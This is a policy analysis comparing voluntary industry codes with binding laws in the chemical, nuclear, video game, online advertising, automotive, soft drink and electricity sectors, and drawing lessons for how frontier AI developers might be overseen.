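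This is a plausible explanation for a rather shaky result. Members' plants had more accidents than non-members' plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12, so the benefit appears only after a statistical correction for which firms chose to join. The corrected figures imply that without the scheme members would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate of non-members. The estimates are also inconsistent, because they show a fall of 5.75 per 100 in accidents linked to the codes or to chemical processes, but a fall of only 2.99 in all accidents, which include those. The main results are significant only at the weakest conventional level, and the effect on fatal accidents isn't significant even at that level. A simpler method, which matches members' plants with similar plants outside the scheme, gives a reduction of 0.66 per 100. Responsible Care may well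 have prevented some accidents, but probably far fewer than 69% of them.

### Outside checks arrive

By 2002 the programme's managers had accepted that it needed to change. Its vice president, Terry Yosie, told the Duke Chronicle, the student newspaper at Lenox's university, that they were taking the research seriously (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The association replaced the old codes with a management system, and from 2005 it required members to get independent certification.

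If the lack of outside checks had been the only problem, third-party certification should have improved members' performance. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

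One likely reason is that certifiers checked whether a company had a system for setting goals and tracking its progress, but there was still no required level of emissions. The law had also come to require much of what Responsible Care did, which left certification less to add. Quality Digest reports that 87% of the programme went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002.

### How INPO inspects and grades

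The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, threatened the whole nuclear industry. Utilities cancelled about 100 planned reactors in the years that followed. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of the industry's transformation, takes its title from the same idea. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards and said the industry must also set and police its own. The utilities founded INPO two months later, in December 1979.

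The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for the oil industry. It reported that INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks preparing and two weeks at the plant, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies, and another week or two writing and reviewing their report. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it didn't lose its experts to the companies they inspected.

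Each site received a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and showed them all the grades. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant the plant had to shut, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote one chief executive who called the method "management by embarrassment".

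Leading chemical executives also pressured laggards at industry meetings, and the oil spill commission attributes much of Responsible Care's success to this pressure. But chemical executives had to rely on what each company reported about itself, while utility executives saw grades from inspectors who had spent two weeks inside the plant.

INPO keeps the grades secret from the public. At first it sent its written reports to the whole industry, hoping to shame poor performers, but inspectors softened their language because utilities worried about what the reports might reveal. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its head later testified that discussions became more candid. The secrecy is a drawback for anyone who wants to copy the scheme, because the public has to trust grades it cannot see.

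INPO also doesn't lobby. The American Petroleum Institute, by contrast, writes safety standards for oil companies and campaigns on their behalf. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator". The chemical association likewise began as a way to protect its members from harmful regulation.

### Insurance, shared liability and the regulator

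Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company owned by the industry, covers plant owners for damage to their own sites and charges lower premiums to sites with good grades. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer it had equivalent oversight, and would probably risk losing its cover. No owner had left when the commission reported. Although the law does not require membership, it is therefore close to compulsory for a utility that wants insurance.

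A separate arrangement, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, covers harm to the public. Plant owners buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of every large reactor in the country have to pay up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calculates that, with 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers together provide up to $15.5 billion. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant, which gives it a financial reason to care how other companies run their plants.

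But the Act also limits what the industry has to pay. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, owners must pay a surcharge of up to 5% of the maximum contribution for each reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Beyond that, Congress would decide whether to provide more help. Congress set the limit partly because fear of huge claims was keeping private companies out of nuclear power (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, 2021). Under the Act, owners therefore share about the first $16 billion of the public's losses and pay nothing above that.

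The last support is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. INPO meets it four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric, showed the NRC's importance. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. Further inspections, a stern letter and a private meeting with the company's chief executive failed to fix the problems. INPO's concerns then prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut. A panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

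People in the nuclear industry remember Peach Bottom as the moment when INPO proved its power. But peer pressure failed there through several rounds of inspection, until the NRC, which had legal authority, stepped in. In a brief comparison of the two industries, King and Lenox borrow Rees's image of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

### How much credit does INPO deserve?

US nuclear plants have improved greatly since the 1980s, when a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 it produced about 91% and typically had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. These figures come from testimony by INPO's chief executive, reported in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Taylor and Wolak cite research showing that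 the risk of an unplanned outage fell faster after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants that had been worst.

The US has also had no major reactor accident since 1979, but such accidents are so rare that this is weaker evidence of improved safety than it may seem. Before Three Mile Island, US reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years without a major event (Wallace, 2011, *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*). Roughly 100 reactors have been in service for most of the time since, probably adding another 4,500 reactor-years. If the risk had stayed constant, there would be about an 8% chance of the only major accident coming so early. So the risk probably fell, but the accident record alone isn't enough to be sure of that or to establish why.

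Other changes besides INPO may also have contributed to the improvement at nuclear plants. The NRC changed its own oversight after the accident. Companies with many reactors bought out smaller owners and ran all their plants the same way. Some state regulators began to pay utilities more for keeping their reactors running, and competitive electricity markets later had a similar effect. Taylor and Wolak list all of these and consider INPO a major factor, but they don't try to measure how much of the improvement it caused.

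Researchers can't easily measure INPO's effect by comparing members with non-members, because every utility with a reactor belongs to it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where almost all firms join at once. Only about a third of chemical plants belonged to Responsible Care firms, so researchers could compare them with the rest. The evidence that INPO succeeded is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution. A similar study of nuclear plants, if one were possible, might show that the NRC deserves most of the credit.

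Nuclear owners also had a strong financial interest in much of what INPO wanted. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, according to INPO, so avoiding one is good for both safety and profit. But safety and profit can also conflict. Taylor and Wolak point out that a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run, while the price of electricity in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011. An owner whose reactor had a worrying fault would be tempted to keep it running while prices were that high.

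### Reactor start-ups that may not join

INPO's hold over the industry could weaken as new companies enter it. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics thought it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors.

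The start-ups have some good reasons to wait. INPO built its methods around large conventional plants, and many of the new companies have only designs on paper. Even so, INPO had 11 reactor suppliers in the programme and had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. Insurers also refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, which may lead some of the reluctant companies to join once they have reactors to insure.

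Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by the strength of the industry's own safety culture, and told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That argument applies only to companies that belong to INPO. A start-up outside it could get less scrutiny from both its peers and the government, while an accident at its reactor would still hurt every other owner.

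### Which of these features do AI developers have?

Frontier AI developers, like nuclear utilities, are helpfully few enough that their chief executives could meet in one room. But they have much less of what made such meetings effective in the nuclear industry.

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO | US frontier AI developers, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Who checks** | The company itself, with optional peer review | Peers and permanent staff, about every two years | Outside testers for some models; companies have promised outside audits |
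| **Cost of a bad result** | Expulsion in theory, never used by 2000 | Embarrassment, higher premiums, pressure to shut the plant | No penalty from the industry |
| **Losses that firms share** | Reputation | Reputation, insurance costs and liability for accidents | Reputation |
| **Regulator in reserve** | Enforced the law but not the codes | Licenses every reactor and can close it | Can intervene, but does not license models |

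Verification is the feature that AI companies are closest to having. Outside bodies tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, and the companies that signed the White House Accord promised audits. The experience of Responsible Care suggests that the value of these audits will depend on what the auditors examine. INPO's inspectors looked at how people ran the reactor, whereas an audit that only confirms that a company follows its own safety policy would resemble the certification that had no measurable effect on chemical plants.

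The AI industry mostly lacks the sanctions and shared losses that nuclear utilities faced. No AI industry body can give a developer a grade that raises its insurance premium, and no law makes one developer pay for another's accident. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the order applied only to Anthropic, and its competitors could keep selling theirs. Most utilities sold power at regulated prices, so they had less to gain from a rival's trouble and could lend each other staff and share methods fairly freely. AI developers compete for the same customers and have more reason to keep their methods secret.

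The June order was also an improvised use of export law. The US has no AI agency with its own experts and the power to issue licenses, although the bodies that Amodei and Hassabis have proposed would partly fill that gap.

Even with such an agency, AI companies might not feel like hostages of one another. Taylor and Wolak argue that nuclear owners feared for the whole industry because a country can give up nuclear power after an accident and get its electricity from other sources, as Germany has. Banks had less to fear, because governments regard finance as essential and limit the damage to the industry as a whole. US officials who say the greatest risk is losing the lead in AI are treating AI more like finance than nuclear power.

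## What happened when an industry code took the place of a threatened law?

The US video game and online advertising industries both offered a code of conduct when a law looked possible, and Congress passed neither law. Game ratings have lasted for more than 30 years, and shops eventually enforced them fairly well. The advertising code lost most of its members within two years, and most of its recovery came after regulators took an interest again. Neither industry had inspectors like INPO's or a regulator that licensed its members, so both started out more like today's AI developers than nuclear power did.

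### Age ratings for video games

In December 1993, members of two US Senate committees held a hearing on violent video games after an outcry over titles such as *Mortal Kombat*, in which a player could end a fight by tearing out an opponent's heart. Senator Joseph Lieberman then introduced a bill to create a federal commission that could impose ratings if the industry's own system was inadequate. A second hearing followed in March 1994. That September the industry's new trade association set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), a nonprofit body that assigns age ratings, and the bill never became law.

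To get a rating for a boxed game, a publisher fills in a questionnaire and sends the ESRB a video of the game's most extreme content. Trained raters watch the video and agree on a category, such as Teen or Mature (M, for ages 17 and over). The ESRB can fine a publisher that hides something, but its raters don't play the whole game before release, so they depend on the publisher to show them all the relevant content. A 2006 Senate bill would have given raters the full game to play, but it failed.

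No federal law requires publishers to get their games rated, but Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft control which games run on their consoles, and they require a rating. Most large shops also refuse to stock unrated games. Consoles have parental controls that can block games by rating. The main gap is on computers, where a developer can sell a game online without a rating.

A rating only informs parents unless shops refuse to sell M-rated games to children. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. *FTC Goes Undercover to Study Ratings Enforcement by Entertainment Industry* (2013), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that President Clinton asked the FTC in June 1999 to study the marketing of violent entertainment to children. The FTC sent children aged 13 to 16 into shops without a parent to try to buy M-rated games.

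| Year of test | Share of children who could buy an M-rated game |
| --- | --- |
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005 | 42% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

(The figures up to 2005 come from an FTC press release, the 2009 figure from the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009), and the last two from the gaming site GameSpot.)

The ratings were six years old when testing began, and 85% of the children could still buy an M-rated game. The industry had satisfied Congress long before it did much to keep these games away from children. This fits the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, in which people gave a weak programme most of the credit they gave a demanding one.

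The improvement came once a government agency, the FTC, was publishing figures, but other things changed too. Large retailers joined an ESRB council that sends in its own test shoppers twice a year. Members of Congress also kept proposing bills, including one in 2005 to fine shops that sold M-rated games to minors. Publicity alone doesn't seem to be enough, because music shops did much worse in the same kind of FTC test. They turned away more than half of the children for the first time in 2012, according to an FTC press release on that year's test.

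Several states tried to make shops refuse these sales. A 2005 California law banned selling or renting certain violent games to anyone under 18, with a fine of up to $1,000. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck it down 7–2 because the constitutional right to free speech covers video games. The majority also cited the FTC's findings as evidence that the voluntary system left only a modest gap for a law to fill, so the code helped to defeat a law in court as well as in Congress.

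The ruling makes the game ratings a less impressive example of self-regulation, because if Congress had banned these sales in 1994, the courts might well have struck that ban down too. The ratings probably did better than an unenforceable law would have, but that would not have been hard.

### A privacy code for online advertising

In the late 1990s, advertising networks such as DoubleClick placed ads on many unrelated websites. They used cookies, small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, to follow people from site to site and guess what they might buy. Most people didn't know this, because they saw only the site they were visiting. At an FTC workshop in November 1999, the leading networks announced that they would regulate themselves through a new body, the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI).

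The NAI negotiated its code with government officials and published it in July 2000. Members promised to let people opt out of tracking, and to get permission before linking someone's name to browsing data already collected anonymously. They also promised not to build profiles from sensitive medical or financial information about identifiable people. An outside body would check compliance, and if the NAI couldn't find one within six months, its members would undergo audits and publish the results.

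In the FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000), the commissioners praised the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) code but voted four to one to ask Congress for "backstop legislation." NAI members had over 90% of the market, measured by revenue and ads served, but the code could not bind the remaining companies, new entrants or members that dropped out. The proposed law would have set basic standards for everyone, and a company could have met them by following an approved industry code.

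Orson Swindle, the commissioner who voted against asking Congress for a law, objected to regulating a whole industry because of the 10% outside the NAI, whom the majority couldn't identify. He also feared that the request would discourage companies from looking for voluntary solutions. Congress didn't pass the law, so the code had to work without it.

In *The Network Advertising Initiative*, a review for the nonprofit research group World Privacy Forum, Dixon (2007) used archived copies of the NAI's website to work out who had belonged to the group. The later figures in this table come from the NAI.

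| Date | Full members | Pressure from government at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2000 | 12 | The FTC had asked for a law in July |
| November 2002 | 2 | Congress had not acted on the request |
| November 2006 | 8 | Consumer groups had just complained to the FTC |
| August 2007 | 10 | The FTC was about to hold a new workshop |
| February 2010 | 40 | An FTC commissioner had given the industry a "last clear chance" |
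| February 2011 | 61 | FTC staff had proposed a broad privacy framework |

Dixon blames the collapse on the loss of outside pressure, as the model of a fading threat would predict. The dot-com crash probably explains some of it, since several early members merged or went out of business. One of the original 12 was also already a division of another. But the crash less easily explains why 24/7 Media, a founding member that survived it, had moved by 2002 to a new "associate" category, whose members didn't have to follow the code. By 2004 it was a full member again. In 2005 and 2006 the NAI had 17 associates, more than twice its number of full members.

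Government pressure doesn't explain everything, though. Membership had already recovered from two to eight by November 2006, when the consumer groups complained. The number of members also exaggerates the collapse, because DoubleClick, one of the largest networks, never left.

Dixon also found serious problems with the code itself. To opt out, a person had to keep a special cookie in their browser, so anyone who deleted their cookies to protect their privacy also cancelled their opt-out. The code didn't cover newer tracking methods, such as files stored by Adobe's Flash video player.

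Enforcement became harder to check over time. The NAI had chosen TRUSTe, a company that certifies websites' privacy practices, to handle complaints. In 2002 TRUSTe reported how many complaints it received about the NAI and what they concerned. From 2003 it reported only the complaints it had resolved, in 2005 it stopped breaking them down by type, and after August 2006 it reported nothing specific to the NAI. Dixon found no public evidence of audits. TRUSTe was supposed to be independent, but in 2005 it was an associate member of the NAI.

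Harbour (2009), then an FTC commissioner, largely agreed with this account. She wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour Regarding Staff Report* that the industry had taken its eyes "off the ball" until the 2006 complaint revived the FTC's interest, and then the industry's. FTC staff proposed their own principles in December 2007, and within weeks the NAI (2008) announced it would revise its code. A *New York Times* article quoted in beSpacific's *The Network Advertising Initiative's Self-Regulatory Code of Conduct 2008* described the aim as "to head off potential legislation". Harbour considered the new code better than the old one but still weaker than the staff's proposals. Another commissioner, Jon Leibowitz, gave the "last clear chance" warning in February 2009, according to CDT's *Neither a Retreat Nor an Imprimatur*.

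*Comments of the Network Advertising Initiative* (2010) defended the revised scheme. The NAI's 40 members included 14 of the 15 largest advertising networks. Three staff lawyers now reviewed members every year by reading their contracts and policies, interviewing executives and testing their opt-out tools. In the first review, they found that ten companies had not disclosed how long they kept people's data. Six had corrected this by the end of 2009, and the other four promised to. The NAI could also expel a member, publicise the expulsion or refer the company to the FTC. Members had to declare publicly each year that they complied, so the FTC could act against a member whose declaration was false.

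These were real improvements, and Dixon later called the NAI's changes "profound". But the reviewers now worked for the NAI, which depended on the companies they were reviewing. The NAI's estimate that its members accounted for 85% of behavioural advertising activity on major websites would also have left out any company that tracked people without admitting it. The reviewers browsed the 100 most popular US sites for five to ten minutes each, noted which companies set cookies, and counted only those whose stated practices included this kind of advertising.

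The scheme has survived, and the NAI (2026) describes itself as the leading self-regulatory association for digital advertising. Several states have since given people a legal right to opt out of targeted advertising.

### Why the game ratings worked better

Breaches of the game code are much easier to see. Anyone can play a game and compare it with its label. In 2005 players found a way to unlock a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The ESRB soon changed the game's rating from Mature to Adults Only, and major retailers stopped selling it. The FTC could also check shops easily by sending teenagers to try to buy games. By contrast, people online can't see what a network records about them or whether it respects their choice to opt out.

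The game industry also had gatekeepers that could exclude offenders. A publisher that ignored the ESRB would lose access to the consoles and most big shops, so it had little chance of free riding on its competitors' restraint. An advertising network, by contrast, could leave the NAI and keep its customers, and Dixon found that companies had left and rejoined without any apparent consequence.

Console makers and large retailers had their own reasons to take part, since they sell to families. Enforcement was weaker among sellers with no national brand to protect. In the 2005 test, children could buy M-rated games 35% of the time from national sellers but 63% of the time from regional and local ones.

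The codes also cost their members different amounts. A shop that turns children away loses a few sales, and some of those children will come back with a parent. Tracking, however, was central to the networks' business. The NAI's *Comments of the Network Advertising Initiative re Preliminary FTC Staff Report* (2011) cite a study in which ads based on tracking sold for twice the price of ordinary ones. Each person who opted out could therefore cost a network money, so networks had a reason to make opting out difficult if nobody was monitoring them.

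The threat of a law lasted longer for games. Congress and the states kept proposing restrictions, and the FTC kept testing. The 2011 ruling removed most of the legal threat, but children were no more successful in the FTC's 2012 test than in the previous one. This is only one test, done soon after the ruling while the FTC was still watching, but it suggests that a code can outlast the threat that produced it if gatekeepers have their own reasons to enforce it. The advertising code had no such gatekeepers, so it depended much more on a threat that faded almost immediately.

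### Mislabelled games and dangerous AI models

A mislabelled game does limited harm. The American Psychological Association links violent games to aggressive behaviour but finds insufficient evidence that they cause violent crime. A parent can take an unsuitable game away from a child, and the ESRB can correct the label. A dangerous AI model can hurt people who never chose to use it, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

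A voluntary scheme can tolerate more failures when each one does little damage and few people keep trying until they succeed. If each shop has a 13% chance of selling an M-rated game to a child, independently of the others, a child who tries five shops has about a 50% chance of getting the game (1 − 0.87⁵). The ratings are still useful to parents, because most children won't try five shops and an occasional failure does little damage. But an attacker looking for help with a biological weapon might well try every available AI model, and one success could be a disaster.

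Online tracking is a closer comparison in some respects. The harm is hard to see, and, as Harbour pointed out, a company can't simply recall data once it has shared it. But the harm is usually spread across millions of people and builds up gradually, so regulators could let the advertising code fail for several years and then press for a better one. They might not get a second chance after a catastrophe caused by AI.

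Cloud companies that rent out computing power could act as gatekeepers for AI by refusing to serve developers that skip safety tests, much as console makers refuse unrated games. However, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also invest in AI developers or compete with them, so they have mixed motives. They also couldn't stop anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

The game ratings are a better model for AI products whose main risk is being unsuitable for children, such as companion chatbots. App stores could require an age rating, parents could see it, and a regulator could have testers pose as 14-year-olds and publish the results. It's much harder for an outsider to check whether a company has safely contained a model it hasn't released, because the company can refuse access unless a law requires it.

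## What changed when a voluntary measure was replaced by a law?

Companies have usually done more under laws than under voluntary measures, but mainly on whatever the law measured. Carmakers in the European Union cut emissions in laboratory tests, but emissions on the road barely fell for a decade. British drinks companies removed far more sugar under a levy than food companies did voluntarily, though drinks are easier to change. The US made its electricity standards compulsory after power companies ignored voluntary ones, but it is hard to show how much the grid improved. Automatic braking in US cars is the exception. Carmakers fitted it years before any law required it, though to a much lower standard than the regulator later set.

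None of these cases is a clean experiment, because other things changed along with the law.

### Carbon dioxide from cars in the EU

In 1998 European carmakers pledged to cut the average new car's emissions to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. They missed the target, and the average was still 145.7 grams in 2009. That year the EU passed a regulation with a target of 130 grams by 2015. Each manufacturer got its own target, and any that exceeded it had to pay a penalty.

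The regulation worked, judging by reported emissions. The European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024) found that the industry missed the target in the first three years and then met it every year until 2020, when a stricter one took effect. By 2019 the average was 122.3 grams, 16% lower than in 2009.

These averages come from a laboratory test designed in the 1970s, and carmakers exploited its loopholes. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimates that emissions on the road were 17% higher than the test results in 2009 and about 38% higher in 2018. The auditors put the real fall before 2020 at less than 7%. It may have been even smaller, since adding 17% to the 2009 test average gives about 170 grams and adding 38% to the 2019 average gives about 169.

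The payments depended on the test result, so a carmaker could avoid them by improving that result alone. The EU was slow to fix this. The European Commission began sponsoring work on a better test in 2007, and a 2015 scandal over diesel cars rigged to pass pollution tests sped up its approval. But results from the new test didn't count towards the targets until 2021. Since then, every new car has also had to carry a meter that records its actual fuel use. Checks on manufacturers remain patchy, and authorities in two of the three countries the auditors visited had not carried out all the required checks.

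Emissions on the road began to fall steadily in 2020, when the target dropped to 95 grams. Electric cars rose from 2.2% of new registrations in 2019 to 13.5% in 2022. An electric car emits no CO₂ in the laboratory or on the road, so carmakers who sold more of them to improve their laboratory results also reduced emissions on the road. Plug-in hybrids, which have both a battery and an engine, were an exception. They averaged 39.6 grams in the test, which was based on the assumption that people would mostly drive them on electricity, but 139.4 grams on the road.

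The real emissions of ordinary new cars hardly fell between 2010 and 2022. Those of diesel cars stayed the same, and those of petrol cars fell by 4.6%. Engines became more efficient, but cars also became about 10% heavier and 25% more powerful.

The penalties also became more serious in 2020. Carmakers paid about €20 million in total for the years 2013 to 2019, and almost €500 million for 2020 alone. They might have owed up to €13 billion for 2020 without various concessions, such as leaving out the dirtiest 5% of each company's cars. (That figure assumes they would have sold the same cars anyway, which is unlikely with so much money at stake.)

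The regulation therefore accounts for lower test results before 2020 and for part of the switch to electric cars since then. Governments also encouraged the switch by offering buyers subsidies, free parking and exemptions from road tax. It is unclear whether the law did better than the pledge on the road, because both relied on laboratory figures.

### Sugar in the UK

In 2016 the UK government started a voluntary programme that asked the food industry to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the foods that contribute most to children's sugar intake. The same year, the government announced a levy on sugary soft drinks, which began in April 2018. A company can keep its recipe if it pays the levy. Drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres are exempt, and the rate is higher for those with 8 grams or more.

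*Sugar reduction* (Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, 2022), the government's final progress report on the foods, also covers drinks. The government had added fruit juices and milk-based drinks to the voluntary programme in 2018 because they were outside the levy.

| Products | Measure | Goal | Change in average sugar content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foods sold in shops | Voluntary | −20% by 2020 | −3.5% (2015 to 2020) |
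| Foods sold by restaurants, cafes and takeaways | Voluntary | −20% by 2020 | −0.2% (2017 to 2020) |
| Bottled and packaged milk-based drinks | Voluntary | −20% by 2021 | −29.7% (2017 to 2020) |
| Blended fruit juices | Voluntary | −5% by 2021 | −2.8% (2017 to 2020) |
| Soft drinks covered by the levy | Levy | No set target | −46% (2015 to 2020) |

(The averages give more weight to products that sell more, except in the second row, where the government had no sales figures for individual products.)

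The milk-based drinks beat their goal a year early without a levy, which suggests that much of the gap between 3.5% and 46% comes from the products. A drinks company can replace sugar with a sweetener fairly easily, whereas sugar makes up much of the bulk of a chocolate bar. Cuts also varied a lot among the foods, from 14.9% in breakfast cereals to 0.9% in chocolate. Just Food's *UK manufacturers fell short on sugar reduction targets* quotes Graham MacGregor, who chaired the campaign group Action on Sugar, as concluding that voluntary reformulation "simply does not work". The first and last rows of the table seem to prove his point, but they compare different kinds of product.

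The milk-based drinks aren't a purely voluntary case either, because their makers had just seen the government tax other drinks and may have cut sugar to avoid a tax on their own.

The best evidence for the levy is how sales changed around its thresholds. Between 2015 and 2020, sales of drinks with 5 to 8 grams of sugar fell by more than 80%, and sales of those with over 8 grams more than halved. Sales of drinks below 5 grams, which are exempt, grew by more than 1.5 billion litres. A general shift towards healthier drinks could explain some of this, but not why sales fell so sharply just above the 5-gram threshold.

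Companies also acted before they had to pay the levy. *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK*, a study of 7,377 products, found that average sugar content fell from 4.4 to 2.9 grams per 100 millilitres between 2015 and 2018. The levy was in force for only the last few months of that period. A law with a known start date and cost can therefore work very well as a threat, and much better than a bill that may never pass.

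Average sugar content is an imperfect measure of what people consume. In sweet spreads it fell by 10.1%, largely because people bought more peanut butter, which has less sugar than jam or chocolate spread. The total amount of sugar sold in foods in the voluntary programme rose by 7.1% because shoppers bought more of them, partly because the pandemic kept people at home. By contrast, households bought between 28% and 38% less sugar in drinks covered by the levy, depending on their social group, even though total sales of these drinks grew by 21%.

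The levy probably caused most of the fall in the sugar content of soft drinks. A similar levy on biscuits might not cut their sugar by 46%, because biscuit makers could find it cheaper to pay the levy than to change their recipes.

### The North American power grid

Electric utilities in the US and Canada share a network, so one company's mistake can cut off power to another company's customers. Until 2007, US utilities had only voluntary reliability standards, set by an industry body called the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC). The standards covered the right problems, but nobody could fine a company for ignoring them.

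On 14 August 2003 the largest blackout in North American history hit eight US states and the province of Ontario. Up to 50 million people lost power, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later* (2004). The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded in its final report, *August 14th Blackout* (2004), that the industry could have prevented it. CBS News reported at the time that an Ohio power company and others whose failures led to the blackout had largely ignored many of the voluntary rules.

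The task force found that the blackout's causes were "strikingly similar" to those of previous major outages, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). Companies had already seen what could go wrong and had rules for avoiding it, so the blackout is stronger evidence against voluntary compliance than an isolated accident would be.

The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. Congress authorised this in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the standards became enforceable in 2007. The Act left writing and enforcing them to an industry-run organisation, a role NERC took on, under a federal regulator's supervision. (Hassabis's proposed standards body for AI would have a similar structure.) The task force's *Final Report on the Implementation of the Task Force Recommendations* describes both countries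 as working towards compatible systems of enforceable standards under this organisation.

The Act clearly changed what happens to a company that breaks the rules. Its effect on blackouts is much harder to establish because blackouts this large are rare. If one happened every 20 years on average, there would be about a 60% chance of getting through any decade without one, even if the grid had become no safer.

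Penalties were also only one of many changes. The task force called for better training and certification of grid operators, stronger physical and cyber security, and funding that would make NERC independent of the companies it oversees. If the grid did become more reliable, any of these could have helped. Compulsory standards can also be poor. Federal auditors found that the industry's later cybersecurity rules fell short of recognised best practice.

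The case therefore offers good evidence that the voluntary system failed, and only weak evidence about how well the compulsory one works.

### Automatic emergency braking in the US

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors such as cameras and radar to detect an imminent crash, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In September 2015 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), challenged carmakers to make it standard. It did so jointly with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Six months later, 20 companies with more than 99% of the US market agreed. NHTSA's *U.S. DOT and IIHS announce historic commitment of 20 automakers* (2016) estimated that the pledge would make automatic braking standard three years sooner than a regulation could.

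Each of the 20 companies promised to fit automatic emergency braking to at least 95% of its vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds by the production year that ended in August 2023. By August 2020 ten companies had reached 95%, but five had fitted it to fewer than half of their vehicles, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). General Motors went from 73% to 98% in the final year. All 20 met the deadline, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

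A second deadline, in 2026, added pickups and vans of up to 10,000 pounds. Carmakers met it too, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). This target was easier than it looks, because the 95% threshold applied to a company's whole output. In 2023 General Motors was already above the threshold, although only 6% of its heavier vehicles had automatic braking.

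Several things made this pledge easier to keep than the others. Nearly the whole industry joined, so no company had to worry much about free riders. IIHS published each company's percentage, which showed who was behind. The brakes also benefit car buyers, and carmakers get better safety ratings for fitting them.

But the pledge's requirements were modest. To qualify, a car had to slow down by at least 10 miles per hour (mph) in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car travelling at 25 mph could therefore pass even if it hit the vehicle in front at 15 mph. That slowdown is valuable because it removes almost two-thirds of the crash's energy, but it does not prevent the crash. Carmakers also vouched for their own systems' performance.

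In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a binding rule, which the agency issued in 2024. NHTSA says in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that it went further than the pledge mainly because the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur in crashes at more than 25 mph. Under the rule, cars must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. Most carmakers have until September 2029 to comply.

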